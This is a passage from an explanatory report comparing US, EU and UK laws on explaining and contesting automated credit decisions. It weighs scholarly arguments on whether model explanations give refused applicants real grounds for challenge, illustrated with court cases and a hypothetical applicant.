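| Law | Trigger | Content of reasons | Factors the applicant cannot change | Who reviews | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Adverse action, by a person or a computer | Specific principal reasons | Lender must state them if principal | Nobody | Private suit over the notice or discrimination |
| GDPR | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied | No exemption from explanation; limits on sensitive data | A person at the firm | Complaint to regulator, or suit for damages |
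| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Clear explanation, including logic and risks | No exemption; sensitive data barred | A person at the lender | Depends on national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on high-risk AI | System's role and main elements of the decision | No special rule | Nobody | Complaint to regulator |
| UK reform | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No special rule; limits on sensitive data | A person at the firm | Complaint to regulator, or suit |
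| Colorado | System materially influences the decision | System's role; types and sources of data on request | No duty to list them | A trained person who can override, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| California | System replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Logic and outcome, on request | No special rule | A person, if the firm offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | State enforcement only |

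None of these laws lets a lender omit a factor from its explanation because the applicant can't change it, and none forbids using a factor in the decision for that reason alone. ECOA is the clearest about what the letter must contain, and its duty applies whether or not the decision was automated. The other laws apply only when the decision involved some degree of automation, but they give the applicant a better way to respond to the lender's reasons.

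### How often people use these rights

There is little evidence on how often people invoke these rights. The court cases show that a determined person can win, but not how many people try. OQ waited more than seven years for a ruling on her score, and CK was still fighting over a €10 contract more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour. Few people would persist for that long, and a loan in 2033 would come too late for Ruth, who needs it now.

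Courts see only the disputes that people fail to settle. A lender may quietly reverse many refusals when customers call, or almost none. To find out, regulators would need to know how many applicants the lender refused, how many asked for a review and how many had the decision reversed.

Under Colorado's new law, the attorney general must report each year from January 2028 on enforcement actions and on the chances given to companies to fix violations. The report does not have to include how many people asked for human review or got a decision changed, and the reporting duty expires in 2030.

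### Explanations that may not support a challenge

A right to contest a decision is of little use if the explanation doesn't give the person grounds to challenge it. Several papers published in 2026 argue that explanations usually fail to provide such grounds. SmarterArticles describes a review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most research meant to connect the law with technical explanation methods fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

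Freiesleben and colleagues give the most precise version of the argument, ranking challenges by what the evidence establishes. From weakest to strongest, the evidence can show that the model's estimates are off for someone similar to the applicant, that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar, that it misjudged what this applicant's own facts support, or that she would actually have repaid. Standard explanations, even combined with common sense, can provide only the first two kinds of evidence.

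The counterfactual the Court suggested in CK's case is one of these standard explanations, so the agency could comply with the judgment and still give her no good grounds for getting the refusal reversed.

Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that European law already gives people some rights to stronger evidence. This is easy to accept for wrong data, because anyone can obtain a copy of her data and have errors corrected. An applicant could also use the right to express a point of view to present evidence that the model never considered, such as Ruth's steady job. Their third kind of evidence, disagreement among equally good models, is harder to obtain because neither European judgment requires a lender to build other models and compare their results.

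They think most disputes will end in negotiation, not in court, so they judge a challenge by the lender's own standards. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should want to know when it has misjudged one of them. This is sensible for clear mistakes, but a bank may prefer to lose a few good borrowers than to pay for every review.

Huang and Grote point to an imbalance in the burden of proof. Developers and lenders have to show that a model is reliable overall, but a person contesting a decision has to find the error in her own case. The GDPR shifts some of this burden to the firm, which must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, including accuracy. In practice, the firm demonstrates this to a regulator or a court, usually after somebody has complained.

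The Wiesbaden court's approach would give Ruth the most information for contesting the decision. She would learn how much her residence counted and why SCHUFA thought it predicted repayment, and could answer that she had moved for a permanent job. A reviewer might agree that people who move for work are safer than the average newcomer. But unless the lender had data on that group, the reviewer would be weighing a plausible explanation against a statistical pattern, and European law does not settle which should prevail.
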